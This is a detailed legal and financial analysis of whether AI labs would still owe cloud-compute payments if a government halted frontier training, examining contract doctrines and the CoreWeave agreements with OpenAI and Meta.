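# Would a government-ordered AI pause release labs from their compute purchase obligations?

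## What labs have promised to pay, and the legal grounds for not paying

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, rent much of their computing power from cloud companies and data center owners. Before borrowing heavily to buy chips and put up buildings, these suppliers usually want a customer to promise years of payments. Together the labs have promised hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it payable whether or not they use the machines. Some researchers and politicians want governments to be able to halt the training of the most powerful models. If a government ordered a lab to stop training, the lab's suppliers would keep billing it, and whether it had to pay would depend on contract law.

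Suppose a lab rents a cluster, a large group of AI chips wired together to work on one job, for five years at $100 million a month, or $6 billion in all. Eighteen months in, the government bans training runs above a certain size. The lab rented the cluster mainly for training and has 42 payments left, worth $4.2 billion. It probably still owes them, though that depends on the wording of the contract and the kind of order the government issues.

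### The forms of compute deal

The simplest way to buy cloud computing is on demand, where customers pay only for what they use. A lab that bought all its computing this way would face little financial risk from a pause. But on-demand service doesn't guarantee access to scarce chips, so large customers commit in advance. *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts* (2026), a guide for customers by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists reserved machines, discounts for committed use and pre-purchased blocks of capacity alongside on-demand service.

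In a reserved-capacity deal, the supplier sets aside particular machines or a stated amount of computing power for a fixed term. These deals are often take-or-pay, meaning the lab promises to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. *The Utilization Assumption*, an essay on the economics of AI chips by Chip on My Shoulder, describes the result as compute turning back into a fixed cost. The hypothetical contract is of this type and costs the lab $100 million a month, even when the lab uses no compute.

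A minimum spend commitment is a promise to spend at least a stated sum with a supplier over a period and to pay any shortfall. It gives a lab somewhat more flexibility in a pause, because the lab has committed to a dollar amount rather than to particular machines. A lab that had promised $6 billion over five years could stop training for a year, keep using the same supplier to serve its existing models, and catch up on the spending later, but the total commitment would stay the same. Many cloud agreements penalize customers who fall short and give them limited rights to adjust or terminate, according to Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* (2026).

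Labs and their suppliers can also lease the chips or the building. Equipment leases often contain a hell-or-high-water clause, which requires the lessee to pay rent whatever happens to the equipment or its use. The lessee may be the cloud company rather than the lab. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS*, a law firm's guide to renting out AI chips as a service, describes arrangements in which a financier buys the chips and leases them to the operator. Clifford Chance (2026) finds that a whole data center campus and the chip services on it can be funded separately, sometimes with different borrowers. So even if a lab escaped its own bill, its supplier might still have to pay two or three others.

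Much of this rigidity comes from lenders. They rely on the customer's payments to service the debt, and A&O Shearman notes that they closely examine any right to terminate when the law changes. Giving a lab such a right would weaken the security its supplier can offer the bank. Contracts have also grown longer. Rallies' *CoreWeave 2026 Compute Capacity Sold Out* reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, moved within two years from contracts of about three years to contracts mostly of five or six. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) explains that even the chipmaker Nvidia now gives some cloud companies its own take-or-pay commitment, which guarantees them a minimum revenue.

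Payments under these contracts generally start when the supplier delivers the capacity, and a very large data center can take 24 to 36 months to build. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* infers that much of the cash cost of contracts from 2025 and 2026 will arrive in 2027 and 2028. If a ban came before delivery, the lab would have little to pay immediately but a very large amount to pay later. Some payments are due earlier, however. Chip on My Shoulder reports from CoreWeave's filings that customers prepay a weighted average of 15% to 25% of the contract's total value.

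### Three kinds of halt, and who receives the order

People use "pause" for quite different events. A training ban is a binding order that forbids labs to train above some limit but lets them keep serving their existing models. A compute shutdown order requires the owner or operator of a data center to switch off or restrict its machines. A requested pause is a halt that labs make at a government's request or by agreement among themselves, without a binding order.

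The contract mainly requires the supplier to provide the cluster and the lab to pay for it. A training ban prevents neither, because the supplier can keep the machines running and the lab can still pay without breaking any law. The lab loses the use it wanted most, but most legal excuses apply only when a party is unable to do what it promised.

Under a compute shutdown order, the supplier cannot perform. The lab's best argument is then that it agreed to pay for working machines and has not received them, so it hardly needs an excuse for not paying. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the fee covers. A hell-or-high-water lease, for example, may require the lab to pay rent even while the machines are shut down.

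McIntyre (2020), a lawyer at Reed Smith, describes a case in which an order directly prevented the promised act. The US government seized more than $12 million in wire transfers that it suspected of being drug money, and the owners sued the banks for failing to complete them. A federal appeals court held that the banks could not be liable because the seizures had made the transfers impossible.

It is harder to tell whether a government order excuses a party to a contract when the order is directed at someone else. *Indirect Governmental Prevention of Performance*, a law review comment, examines an Alaskan dispute in which a developer blamed a federal injunction for its missed building deadlines. The injunction barred the Secretary of the Interior from issuing a construction permit but did not bind the developer. An AI equivalent might be an order to a power company to cut the supply to a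 data center. The data center's operator would have to prove that the order had stopped its own performance.

A lab has the weakest grounds for not paying if the government only requested the pause, since the lab could have refused. However, in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court treated a government request to put military production first as an order when deciding whether to excuse a breach of contract. That ruling helped a manufacturer that delivered late, and a lab would need to persuade a court to extend it to a customer that did not want to pay.

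### Terms in the contract itself

A court looks first at what the parties agreed. *The Courts Have Spoken*, a LexisNexis review of pandemic cases, advises that "You must start—and usually end—with the contract itself." Judges turn to the general doctrines only where the contract doesn't assign a risk.

A force majeure clause excuses or suspends a party's duty to perform when a listed event outside the party's control prevents performance. A party relying on the clause normally has to show that the event is listed, that the party did not cause it, that it actually prevented performance of the duty in question, and that the clause does not exclude that duty. Many clauses also require prompt notice and reasonable efforts to overcome the obstacle.

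Courts read the list strictly. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), a roller-skating rink could not buy the $1 million of liability insurance its lease required, because insurers had pulled out of the market. The lease excused delays from labor disputes, restrictive government regulations, war and "other similar causes". The rink lost its lease because the New York Court of Appeals held that an event must ordinarily appear in the list by name, and that general words at the end cover only things of the same kind.

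If the invented contract lists "acts of government", the lab meets the first requirement, but its defense still fails because the ban has not prevented payment. Contracts often rule out this defense explicitly. The lease in the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Fitness International, LLC v. City Center Ventures, LLC* (2024) counted restrictive laws as force majeure, but not failures "which can be cured by the payment of money". Real compute contracts, including OpenAI's with CoreWeave, have their own wording on these points.

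A change-in-law clause determines who bears the cost when a new law makes performance dearer, harder or illegal. Four details decide most of its value to a lab:

- what counts as law, and in particular whether informal guidance or a request does
- whether the change must come after signature
- whose position has to suffer, and how badly
- what follows, which might be a new price, a suspension or a renegotiation

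A regulatory termination clause goes further and lets a party end the contract because of a government act, usually after notice and sometimes for a fee. It could free the lab from all 42 payments, but that depends largely on the third detail, the trigger. A training ban very likely triggers a clause that applies when the customer may no longer use the service for its intended purpose, but not one that applies only when the service itself becomes unlawful, since hosting a cluster remains legal. A&O Shearman discusses such rights mainly in connection with sanctions and export controls, where the law stops a supplier from serving certain customers, and a clause drafted for those cases may fit a training ban badly.

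Lawyers disagree about how far a force majeure clause displaces the general defenses. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Private Jet Services Group, LLC v. Tauck, Inc* (2024) concerned a contract that resembles a compute deal. A tour company guaranteed an air charter broker at least fifty tours a year and agreed to pay for each one it missed. New Zealand closed its borders in 2020, and the company used only 23. The force majeure clause protected only the broker, which argued that the tour company had therefore implicitly accepted the risk. The court disagreed, holding that the general defenses survive unless a party expressly gives them up. It did not decide whether the tour company's defense would succeed. Crowell & Moring's *Business Disruption and Commercial Contracts (Part 3)* (2020) is more cautious and says that an express clause may rule out a separate impossibility defense while leaving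 frustration of purpose available.

The choice of governing law therefore matters a great deal, and companies often choose New York's, which is unfavorable to a lab trying to avoid payment. *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) cites a study of almost 3,000 contracts from 2002 corporate filings. Excluding merger contracts, about half of those with a choice-of-law clause named New York.

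### Impracticability and government orders

Where the contract is silent, US lawyers usually begin with the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. It is not a statute, and courts follow it as far as they choose. Section 261, which vLex's *Impracticability (Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions)* quotes, contains the doctrine of impracticability; the older and stricter name is impossibility. The party seeking excuse must show that:

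1. an event after signature made its own performance impracticable, meaning illegal, impossible or extremely burdensome;
2. the event was not its fault;
3. both sides had assumed, as a basis of the contract, that the event would not happen;
4. nothing in the contract or the circumstances puts the risk on that party.

Under Section 264, if complying with a government order makes a duty impracticable, the order counts as an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. This helps a lab, but it supplies only the third item on the list. The lab must still show that complying with the ban made *paying* impracticable, and it can comply and still pay. Crowell & Moring write that impossibility likely will not excuse monetary obligations. In the Massachusetts case *Le Fort Enterprises v. Lantern 18* (2023, available on FindLaw), the buyer of a cleaning franchise likewise still owed the seller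 the price.

A higher cost alone rarely excuses a party from a contract either. When the closure of the Suez Canal raised a shipper's cost by about 14% of the contract price, a federal appeals court thought the increase too small to excuse the shipper. The lab has a weaker case because its fee has not risen at all.

New York's rule is narrower still. Under *Kel Kim*, performance is excused only if the contract's subject matter or the means of performing it is destroyed, by an event the parties could not have foreseen or guarded against. Johnston found 195 New York cases that cited or discussed the decision, and only one granted an excuse. In that case, a court order had forbidden contact between the two parties, so performing the contract would have violated the order. The count is limited evidence because it omits disputes that were settled, and Johnston advocates strict enforcement. Still,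 the one successful case resembles a government order forbidding a lab to pay its supplier, which nobody proposes.

The lab would also have trouble arguing that a pause was unforeseeable. Law firms already advise the industry to allocate the risk of regulatory change in these contracts, and a judge applying *Kel Kim* could ask why the lab had not done so.

Some scholars would prefer a more generous rule. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield proposed in 1977 that courts should place the loss on whichever party could more cheaply prevent the risk or insure against it. With a training ban, it is not obvious which party that is. The lab probably knows more about the chance of a ban, and may even have lobbied for or against one, while the supplier can perhaps rent the idle machines to someone who only serves models. Johnston replies that such a test makes every promise uncertain, and that a party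 who wants an excuse should bargain and pay for it. Johnston adds that no judicial opinion has ever applied their test.

### Frustration of purpose

Frustration of purpose fits the lab's complaint much better. It ends a contract when an unexpected event destroys the purpose both sides had for it, even though both can still carry it out.

The doctrine comes from the English Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903). In June 1902 C. S. Henry agreed to hire Paul Krell's flat in Pall Mall, London, for two days to watch the coronation processions of Edward VII. The price was £75, and Henry paid £25 in advance. The King fell ill, the processions did not take place on those days, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50. The court held that he did not owe it, even though he could still have used the flat. The letters that made up the contract did not mention the coronation, but the court also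 considered a notice in the flat's window that had advertised a view of the procession.

Lord Justice Vaughan Williams asked what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented the contract's performance, and whether the event was one the parties could not reasonably have had in mind when they signed. He also considered an example raised in argument, a cab hired at a high price to go to Epsom on the day of the Derby, a famous horse race. If the race was cancelled, the customer would still owe the fare. The race was the customer's reason for the trip, but any other cab would have done as well, and the customer could still insist on the ride. The flat was different because both sides contracted for it as a place to watch the procession.

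Under section 265 of the Restatement, the event must substantially frustrate a party's principal purpose without that party's fault, and both sides must have assumed it would not happen. The Minnesota Supreme Court took two refinements from the official comments. The purpose must be so basic that, as both parties understood, the deal would make little sense without it, and the loss must be too severe to count as a risk the party took on.

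The cluster looks mostly like the cab, not the flat. The supplier sells computing power at a price that many other customers would pay, and the lab can use the same chips to answer its users' queries, or perhaps let another company use them. The lab has a stronger case if the supplier built the cluster to the lab's design for one enormous training run, both sides' documents describe it that way, and the contract forbids other uses or subletting. Even then, the argument would be hard to win under New York law. Johnston's search found no decision since 1987 that excused a party for frustration under that state's law.

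### When the halt is temporary

Most proposed pauses are temporary. Under section 269 of the Restatement, a temporary obstacle suspends a contractual duty only while the obstacle lasts. The duty then resumes, unless performing it at that point would be materially more burdensome than if there had been no obstacle.

The Minnesota court applied this to a gym that had closed under pandemic orders and wanted back $334,922.71 in rent and late fees. The court held that even if the closures had frustrated the lease, they would only have delayed the gym's duty to pay rent. On the same reasoning, a one-year training ban would at best let the lab postpone paying $1.2 billion. The delay could matter to a lab short of cash, but the lab would still owe the money. The lab might argue that AI chips lose value quickly and that paying in arrears for a year of aging machines is materially more burdensome.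 Under the Minnesota ruling, it would have to show more than inconvenience or increased cost.

### Sales of goods, and English law

If a lab buys chips outright, the purchase is instead governed by Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that US states have enacted. Article 2 covers sales of goods. Section 2-615 protects a seller who delivers late or not at all because an unexpected event has made delivery impracticable, or because the seller is complying in good faith with a government order, even one that later turns out to be invalid (Maine Legislature, *§2-615. Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*). A seller who can still deliver part of the goods must allocate what it has. New York has enacted the same section (New York State Senate, *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, 2014).

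The section's text does not excuse a buyer who no longer wants the goods. The official comments and a little case law leave some room for buyers, but most decisions concern sellers. A lab under a training ban would therefore have very little defense, although a chipmaker ordered not to ship would have a good one. The hypothetical contract probably falls outside Article 2 anyway, because the lab is renting a service rather than buying goods.

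English courts handle all of these situations under one doctrine, frustration. It applies when an event after signature makes performance illegal, impossible or radically different from what the parties undertook, provided that neither side was at fault and the contract does not provide for the event. Arguments that performance has become radically different seldom succeed. *Krell* remains good law, as LawTeacher's *Krell v Henry* confirms, but most attempts to rely on it fail.

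The English remedy is also less flexible than the American one. Frustration ends the contract at once for both sides, and English law has no equivalent of section 269, which only suspends the payments. An English judge would have to compare the likely length of the ban with the 42 months remaining. A year's halt would probably leave the contract in force and every payment due on time. A permanent ban would be more likely to end the contract, though the lab would still have to explain why it could not use the cluster for something else.

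### Money already paid

A party excused from future payments does not automatically get back what it has already paid. Recovering that money requires a claim for restitution, the return of a benefit that the other side no longer has a right to keep, which has its own rules. Henry asked for the £25 deposit back but later dropped the claim, so the Court of Appeal never ruled on it. In *Chandler v. Webster*, the other principal coronation case that Anderson discusses, the hirer had paid £100 before the procession was cancelled. The court refused to order a refund and made the hirer pay the balance too, because it had fallen due before the cancellation.

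The Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 has since softened English law by letting a party recover money paid before the frustrating event, though the court may allow the other side something for its expenses. In the United States, section 377 of the Restatement covers the matter (reprinted in McGovern, Lawrence and Hull, *Contracts and Sales*, 2016). At the prepayment rates in CoreWeave's filings, the lab in the invented contract would have paid between $900 million and $1.5 billion in advance. SemiAnalysis describes prepayments large enough to cover the whole cost of building a cluster. A supplier prepaid on that scale would already have spent the money on chips, and could cite that spending as an expense when the lab asked for its money back.

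## What OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave says about government orders

Most compute contracts stay private, but CoreWeave has filed two of its master contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them with redactions. One is an agreement with Meta from December 2023, and the other is the *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which took effect on May 8, 2025. Under the OpenAI agreement, OpenAI's fees stop if a government order makes CoreWeave switch off the machines, but OpenAI almost certainly has to keep paying in full if the order only forbids it to train.

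### The agreement and the orders under it

A master services agreement sets the general terms between a supplier and a customer, who then sign order forms that fix the machines, the price and the dates. In 2025, CoreWeave announced deals with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion in March, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September. CoreWeave (2025) put the total at about $22.4 billion. The March deal runs to October 2030 and the May deal to April 2029, according to *CoreWeave gets additional $4B commitment from OpenAI, boosting deal to nearly $16B* (2025).

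The published agreement probably doesn't cover all of that money. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), a loan document, refers to a separate master agreement with OpenAI dated March 7, 2025, and to an order under it called Phoenix 1. The March deal most likely falls under that older agreement, whose terms may differ. Order forms take precedence over the May agreement under section 13(e) and are confidential under section 6(a), so an order form could contain its own rule for a pause.

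CoreWeave's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), says customers generally buy a specified amount of capacity on a take-or-pay basis, meaning they pay for it whether or not they use it. In the OpenAI agreement, this follows from how the parties defined the service. CoreWeave provides "bare metal" infrastructure, meaning physical servers on which OpenAI installs and runs its own software, and reserves them for OpenAI's exclusive use. CoreWeave therefore meets its obligations by keeping the servers available, even if OpenAI leaves them idle.

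### When CoreWeave may suspend the service

Section 2(d) forbids CoreWeave to cut off OpenAI's access except for a short list of reasons. Two of them involve government orders:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires CoreWeave to suspend service
- a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave or one of its affiliates

CoreWeave may suspend service only for as long as it must to comply. Where the law allows, it must notify OpenAI immediately, share what it knows about the cause, cooperate with reasonable requests to limit the damage and use its best efforts to restart. OpenAI can also ask for CoreWeave's help in challenging an injunction or a law enforcement order, but the clause doesn't extend that help to an agency's demand, which is the form an AI regulator's shutdown order would probably take.

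OpenAI owes no fees for the suspended services until they resume. On these terms, a three-month shutdown of the hypothetical $100-million-a-month cluster would save the lab $300 million and cost the supplier the same amount in revenue. The published text does not extend the term to make up for the lost months or give CoreWeave a standby rate (a reduced fee for keeping the capacity ready).

The one exception is an order or demand that results solely from OpenAI's own breach of the agreement, in which case the fees continue. This could matter during a training ban, because section 3(c) requires OpenAI to obey all applicable laws. If OpenAI trained a model on CoreWeave's machines despite the ban, and a regulator then ordered CoreWeave to cut it off, OpenAI would have to pay for machines it could not use. If the regulator instead shut down every large cluster in the country as a precaution, OpenAI's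 conduct would not be the sole cause, and the fees would stop.

Under section 9(c), CoreWeave cannot terminate the contract for OpenAI's unlawful use of the service. Its remedy is OpenAI's indemnity, a promise to cover CoreWeave's losses from third-party claims, which section 8(a) exempts from the general cap on liability. So a lab that ignored a training ban would probably keep its contract but risk uncapped liability.

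The two items on the list don't cover every kind of government act. If Congress passed a statute banning the operation of large clusters, CoreWeave could cite neither an injunction nor an agency's demand. The same might be true of a presidential order. CoreWeave would then rely on another item in section 2(d), which allows it to suspend service for a force majeure event.

### Force majeure

Section 13(c) lists "government actions or restrictions" as force majeure, alongside war, pandemics and power outages. OpenAI and CoreWeave therefore don't have to rely on the general words at the end of the list, which New York courts read narrowly. Unlike many such clauses, this one protects both companies. But it excludes "either party's payment obligations", and paying is most of what OpenAI has promised to do. The clause therefore gives OpenAI almost no relief if the government stops it from training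 while CoreWeave's machines keep running.

If the government stops CoreWeave, however, the clause frees OpenAI from fees for services that CoreWeave fails to perform as a result. If the failure lasts 30 consecutive days, OpenAI may terminate the affected order form by written notice and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not yet applied to services it performed. CoreWeave has no matching right to terminate. In the invented contract, a lab with these terms could terminate after a month's shutdown and owe none of the 42 remaining payments. It could also wait, pay nothing during the shutdown, and keep its right to the machines once the order ends.

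The 30 days must be consecutive. If a government repeatedly shut down a cluster for three weeks and then let it run for a few days, OpenAI's fees would stop during each shutdown, but OpenAI could not terminate the order. The termination right also covers only the affected order form, so a shutdown at one site would leave OpenAI's orders at other sites in force.

CoreWeave might contest OpenAI's exit. Section 2(d) stops the fees but contains no right to terminate, so CoreWeave could argue that it had suspended service under that section, in response to an agency's demand, and that section 13(c) never applied. It could add that the list in 13(c) ends with "any other similar unforeseeable event", which might imply that the listed events must be unforeseeable too. A pause might not qualify, because officials and labs have discussed pauses openly for years. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument,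 because a shutdown order is a government restriction in the ordinary sense of the words and nothing in section 2(d) excludes such an order from 13(c).

The overlap could also help a lab that had caused its own shutdown. Section 2(d) has an exception for OpenAI's breach, but it applies only to legal orders and agency demands. Section 13(c) cancels fees with no such exception. OpenAI could rely on section 13(c), though a court would probably apply section 2(d) because it is more specific.

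Partial restrictions are harder to analyze. A regulator might limit a data center to half its power, or order CoreWeave to disconnect the fast links that let thousands of chips work on one training run. OpenAI would then receive only part of what it ordered. Section 13(c) preserves OpenAI's duty to pay for services that CoreWeave performs "in whole or in part", but it also delays the resumption of cancelled fees until "full restoration". The most natural reading is that OpenAI pays only for the machines it can use. That reading is easier to apply to a cluster at half power than to one that has all its chips but no fast links, because CoreWeave could call every server available even though the cluster had lost the feature that made it useful for training. The outcome of a dispute would probably depend on the technical specifications in the order form.

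Under a training ban, OpenAI might make the bolder argument that it can terminate because it has itself failed to train for 30 days due to a government restriction. The right to terminate applies to "any failure or delay" caused by force majeure, and those words are not limited to CoreWeave's failures. But OpenAI never promised CoreWeave that it would train anything, so it has not failed to perform a duty. The same sentence of the contract also makes the refund depend on which services CoreWeave has performed. This suggests that the parties had interruptions of CoreWeave's service in mind.

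### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

The published text contains no change-in-law clause, no right to terminate for convenience and no regulatory termination clause beyond the 30-day right. Under section 10(b), either company may terminate if the other commits a material breach and does not cure it, or becomes insolvent. OpenAI could not terminate on these grounds during a training ban, because CoreWeave would be doing everything it had promised.

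If OpenAI refused to pay, it would owe a finance charge at a redacted rate, along with CoreWeave's reasonable costs of collection, including lawyers' fees. After a grace period whose length is redacted, CoreWeave could suspend the service, and section 11(a) would then exempt OpenAI from fees for the services it no longer received. But CoreWeave could instead terminate the contract for non-payment, and section 10(d) sets out what OpenAI would owe in that case.

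CoreWeave redacted the amount OpenAI would owe. The surrounding text implies it is large, because it gives CoreWeave several ways to reduce the debt by reusing the servers and keeps OpenAI liable for any servers CoreWeave cannot sell or transfer. CoreWeave must use its best efforts to find takers, but it need not accept commercially unreasonable terms. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave is not trying hard enough, the two companies' chief executives must agree on how much effort is suitable.

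CoreWeave may sell the servers, transfer them or set them up for a new customer. It must then reduce OpenAI's debt by the revenue from "such transfers or sales". The clause does not clearly require it to deduct rent from a new customer, although renting the machines out again is the obvious choice for a cloud company. OpenAI would argue that a new rental counts as a transfer. If OpenAI lost, CoreWeave could in principle collect twice for the same machines, though a court would probably try to avoid that result.

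OpenAI could gain time by disputing its invoices if it sincerely claimed frustration of purpose. CoreWeave can suspend service for non-payment only over fees that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith, so OpenAI could perhaps keep the service while the companies negotiated. But Section 11(a) also forbids OpenAI to withhold amounts due or set them off against anything CoreWeave owes it.

OpenAI could also argue that the liability cap applies to the payment it would owe after termination. Section 8(a) exempts payments under section 11, which covers the ordinary fees, from the cap, but the payment after termination appears in section 10(d). CoreWeave would reply that this payment is only another name for the unpaid fees. The cap and other figures are redacted, so it isn't possible to tell how much the cap could reduce the payment.

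Under section 11(c), OpenAI must notify CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its fees at any time in the next four months. A pause on training could trigger that duty by scaring off investors, even while OpenAI was paying every bill on time. CoreWeave redacted the text that follows, which may describe what it can do once it receives the notice.

### Meta's terms

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is older and much more favorable to the supplier, and it covers a similar amount of money. Under an order form of March 31, 2026, Meta committed about $21 billion for capacity that runs into 2032, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors. That sum includes an option Meta exercised under an earlier order.

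Section 2(d) of the Meta agreement lets CoreWeave suspend service at its "sole discretion" for several reasons, including a government demand or order requiring it. CoreWeave incurs no "obligation or liability" by suspending, but it must warn Meta as soon as possible, where the law allows, so that Meta can seek a protective order. The section does not mention fees, whereas its counterpart in the OpenAI agreement cancels them.

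Meta has to look for relief in section 15(b), the force majeure clause, which covers "acts of government" but protects only CoreWeave. The clause exempts Meta from fees for services that CoreWeave does not perform, but only after the event has lasted for a period whose length CoreWeave redacted. After another redacted period, Meta can terminate "without cost or liability" and recover its prepaid fees. This termination right is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because Meta may end the whole agreement and not just the affected order.

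If the redacted waiting period for fee relief were 90 days, a customer with the invented contract might have to pay $300 million for a cluster that was switched off. The clause doesn't make clear whether the relief, once it starts, also applies from the first day of the event. Meta could argue that it owes nothing for the waiting period because it agreed to pay for a service and received none. CoreWeave seems to have the stronger argument, which is that the parties would have had little reason to choose a date for fee relief if the fees stopped immediately anyway.

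If CoreWeave terminates its agreement with Meta because of Meta's breach, section 11(c) requires Meta to pay "the balance of all remaining fees" for every order form. CoreWeave may reuse the servers and must deduct any revenue from transfers or sales, but it has no duty to seek that revenue. OpenAI obtained that duty from CoreWeave in its own agreement 17 months later, along with the immediate cancellation of fees. Large labs can evidently negotiate better terms on government orders, at least when the order falls on the supplier.

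### The three kinds of halt under both contracts

| Halt | OpenAI agreement | Deciding clause | Meta agreement | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | OpenAI keeps paying | 13(c): force majeure does not excuse payment | Meta keeps paying | 15(b): force majeure protects only CoreWeave |
| Compute shutdown order | Fees stop at once; OpenAI may end the affected order after 30 consecutive days | 2(d) for fees, 13(c) for termination | Fees stop after one redacted period; Meta may leave after another | 15(b); 2(d) does not mention fees |
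| Requested pause | OpenAI keeps paying | 2(d): only a binding order allows suspension | Meta keeps paying | 2(d) and 15(b): no order compels CoreWeave to stop |

These results assume that no order form changes them. They also leave out the general defenses, which both companies would raise under New York law because both agreements choose it. Meta might worry that it lost those defenses by agreeing to a force majeure clause that protects only CoreWeave. The New Hampshire court in the charter-flight dispute held that a one-sided clause does not by itself remove them, but that ruling does not bind New York courts.

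Frustration of purpose is the only general defense that could help OpenAI much under a training ban, and the documents contain evidence for both sides. CoreWeave announced in September 2025 that the deal would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI could cite that announcement as evidence of the deal's purpose, much as Henry used the notice in the window of Krell's flat. However, section 2(a) lets OpenAI use the machines for any of its business operations, including services to its own customers. CoreWeave also tells investors that its customers can move capacity "seamlessly" between training and inference, the work of running a finished model for users. A judge would probably conclude from those passages that OpenAI had bought general computing power and could still use it.

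The most important choice in designing a pause is who receives the order. Suppose a government wants to stop training runs above a certain size. If it forbids OpenAI to start them, OpenAI bears the cost of the idle machines. If it orders CoreWeave to disable the clusters large enough to run them, OpenAI's fees stop and CoreWeave bears the cost, even though the effect on AI development could be the same. The order to CoreWeave would also interrupt any inference on those clusters, so OpenAI would lose revenue from its users while saving on fees.

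An order to another company that CoreWeave depends on, such as the power company, would have much the same effect as an order to CoreWeave. The OpenAI agreement lists electrical outages as force majeure, and the Meta agreement lists regional power shortages and failures of power systems outside CoreWeave's control. CoreWeave would still have to show that it could not reasonably get around the problem, which the OpenAI agreement requires explicitly. It might not be able to show this for a site with its own generators.

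A government request addressed to CoreWeave raises a different problem, because the OpenAI agreement bars CoreWeave from suspending service "at any time for any reason" outside the list, and a voluntary request is not on it. CoreWeave would therefore breach the contract if it complied by switching off the machines. It could argue that the request was a government action under section 13(c), but it would then have to explain how a request it was free to refuse was beyond its control. The Meta agreement gives CoreWeave slightly more room because it includes a "law enforcement request", though only one that "requires" CoreWeave to act. OpenAI could agree not to object to a suspension, but the two companies would then have to negotiate the fees, and OpenAI would start out owing all of them.

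### Whether a paused lab could pass its capacity on

Section 3(c) of the OpenAI agreement would make it difficult for OpenAI to resell computing capacity it couldn't use during a pause. OpenAI may not rent, lease, resell or otherwise distribute any part of the services to a third party "unless mutually agreed". The clause does not require CoreWeave to be reasonable in deciding whether to agree. CoreWeave would have a motive to refuse, because OpenAI would have to pay it in full either way and, if allowed to resell, would compete with it for customers.

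The restriction does not apply to the "Customer Environment", which is whatever OpenAI deploys or manages on the machines. OpenAI can therefore sell access to its own models, as it does already, and shift chips from training to that business during a ban. It could perhaps also offer a managed platform on which other companies run their own models. It is unclear whether that would count as selling its own environment or reselling CoreWeave's servers, and it might depend on how much control those companies had over the hardware.

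OpenAI could also try to assign the contract to another company, which would take over both the machines and the bills. This is more promising than subletting because section 13(g) requires CoreWeave's consent but doesn't let CoreWeave withhold it unreasonably. OpenAI would need a buyer about as creditworthy as itself, since CoreWeave could reasonably reject a weaker one. OpenAI may assign the whole agreement without consent only to an affiliate, or as part of a merger, a reorganization or a sale of substantially all its assets. CoreWeave redacted a sentence in this clause too.

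Meta similarly needs CoreWeave's written approval to rent out the services. It also needs consent to assign the contract, but CoreWeave cannot unreasonably withhold that consent. Meta may need these permissions less, because it can move spare machines to its other businesses.

Finding someone to take the capacity would be easy in today's market. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported in August that CoreWeave had no capacity left to sell. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a deal that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, through 2032. Nvidia made this promise to CoreWeave, not to OpenAI, and it may not cover machines that OpenAI has reserved but left idle. It would be more useful after a termination, when CoreWeave had the servers back and OpenAI wanted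 to reduce what it owed.

A national training ban would change that market, though. Every lab would have spare machines at once, and the buyers most interested in very large clusters would be under the same ban. Prices would fall unless demand for inference absorbed the surplus. A lab paused alone, perhaps after a safety incident, would lose much less money passing on its capacity than one paused along with all its rivals.

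### CoreWeave's lenders

OpenAI and CoreWeave could settle this by renegotiating, but CoreWeave's banks would have a say. The loan tied to the March 2025 agreement restricts changes to important project contracts, which presumably include OpenAI's. CoreWeave's borrowing companies cannot accept a change that is material and adverse to the lenders. Other changes that matter to the lenders need the consent of the lead banks, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, as long as those banks hold a large enough share of the loan. The banks cannot withhold consent unreasonably, but they could easily justify refusing to let the main customer stop paying.

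Under the same loan, CoreWeave must show each month that what it billed and received under the contract over the previous three months came to at least 85% of the projected amount. If the projected fees were spread evenly, an order to shut down all compute would take CoreWeave below that minimum after about two weeks, well before OpenAI could terminate the contract. CoreWeave could make up the difference with new equity, but since October 28, 2026 it may do so in no more than three consecutive months out of any four. A training ban would not affect the ratio, because CoreWeave would keep billing OpenAI as before.

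The formula also compares three months of bills with the cash projected for a year later, which suggests that OpenAI has about 360 days to pay under the March order. If so, even a shutdown that ended the contract would leave OpenAI with up to a year of unpaid invoices. The May agreement's force majeure clause does not excuse payment for services CoreWeave has already provided, and the March agreement probably has a similar rule. In the invented contract, a year of unpaid invoices would total $1.2 billion.

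CoreWeave could not easily absorb lost fees. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company earned revenue of $3.661 billion, paid $846 million in net interest, or 23% of that revenue, and lost $709 million. Its backlog of signed business stood at about $132.5 billion, but that business would not bring in money to cover interest while the machines were off. OpenAI's right to stop paying during a shutdown would therefore move the loss to CoreWeave, which might not survive a long shutdown, and then to the banks that lent to it.

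## Anthropic's commitments and the cost of a pause

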